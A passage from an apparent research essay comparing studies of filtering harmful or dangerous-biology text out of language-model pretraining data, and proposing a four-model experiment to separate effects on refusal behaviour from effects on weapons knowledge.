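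Rathi and Radford's result is harder to explain, because refusing medical questions is a propensity, yet the model that learned it best had seen the least medical text. Whether a model needs to have seen harmful text may depend on how it can recognise the requests it should refuse. If those requests share a vocabulary, removing the subject from the training data can make them unfamiliar and so easier to recognise. But if they differ from harmless requests only in purpose or tone, the model probably needs to have read examples of both.

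The hypothesis's claim about knowledge has exceptions too. Rathi and Radford's document filter was only somewhat harder to undo than unlearning, and the filtered protein models regained some of their lost ability even from non-viral data. A skill that a model can partly work out from permitted data is less like a precise fact, and filtering may be less effective against it.

The filters' breadth may also explain the different results. Maini and colleagues excluded every page that their classifiers rated even mildly harmful, on any subject, from their safe-only model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed only documents related to dangerous biology, so their models could still learn about crime, cruelty, war and most other harms. A narrow filter might leave plenty of material for learning to recognise harm, including news reports that describe a biological attack without explaining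 how to carry one out. If so, the biology filter may have succeeded and the general one failed more because of how much each removed than because of any difference between knowledge and propensities.

Researchers could separate these explanations by pretraining four models: one on unfiltered text, one on text without technical weapons documents, one on text without general descriptions of harm, and one on text without either. They would then give all four the same refusal training and the same tests of refusal and weapons knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing the technical documents should reduce weapons knowledge without weakening refusals, while removing the general descriptions should weaken refusals but leave most of the knowledge intact.
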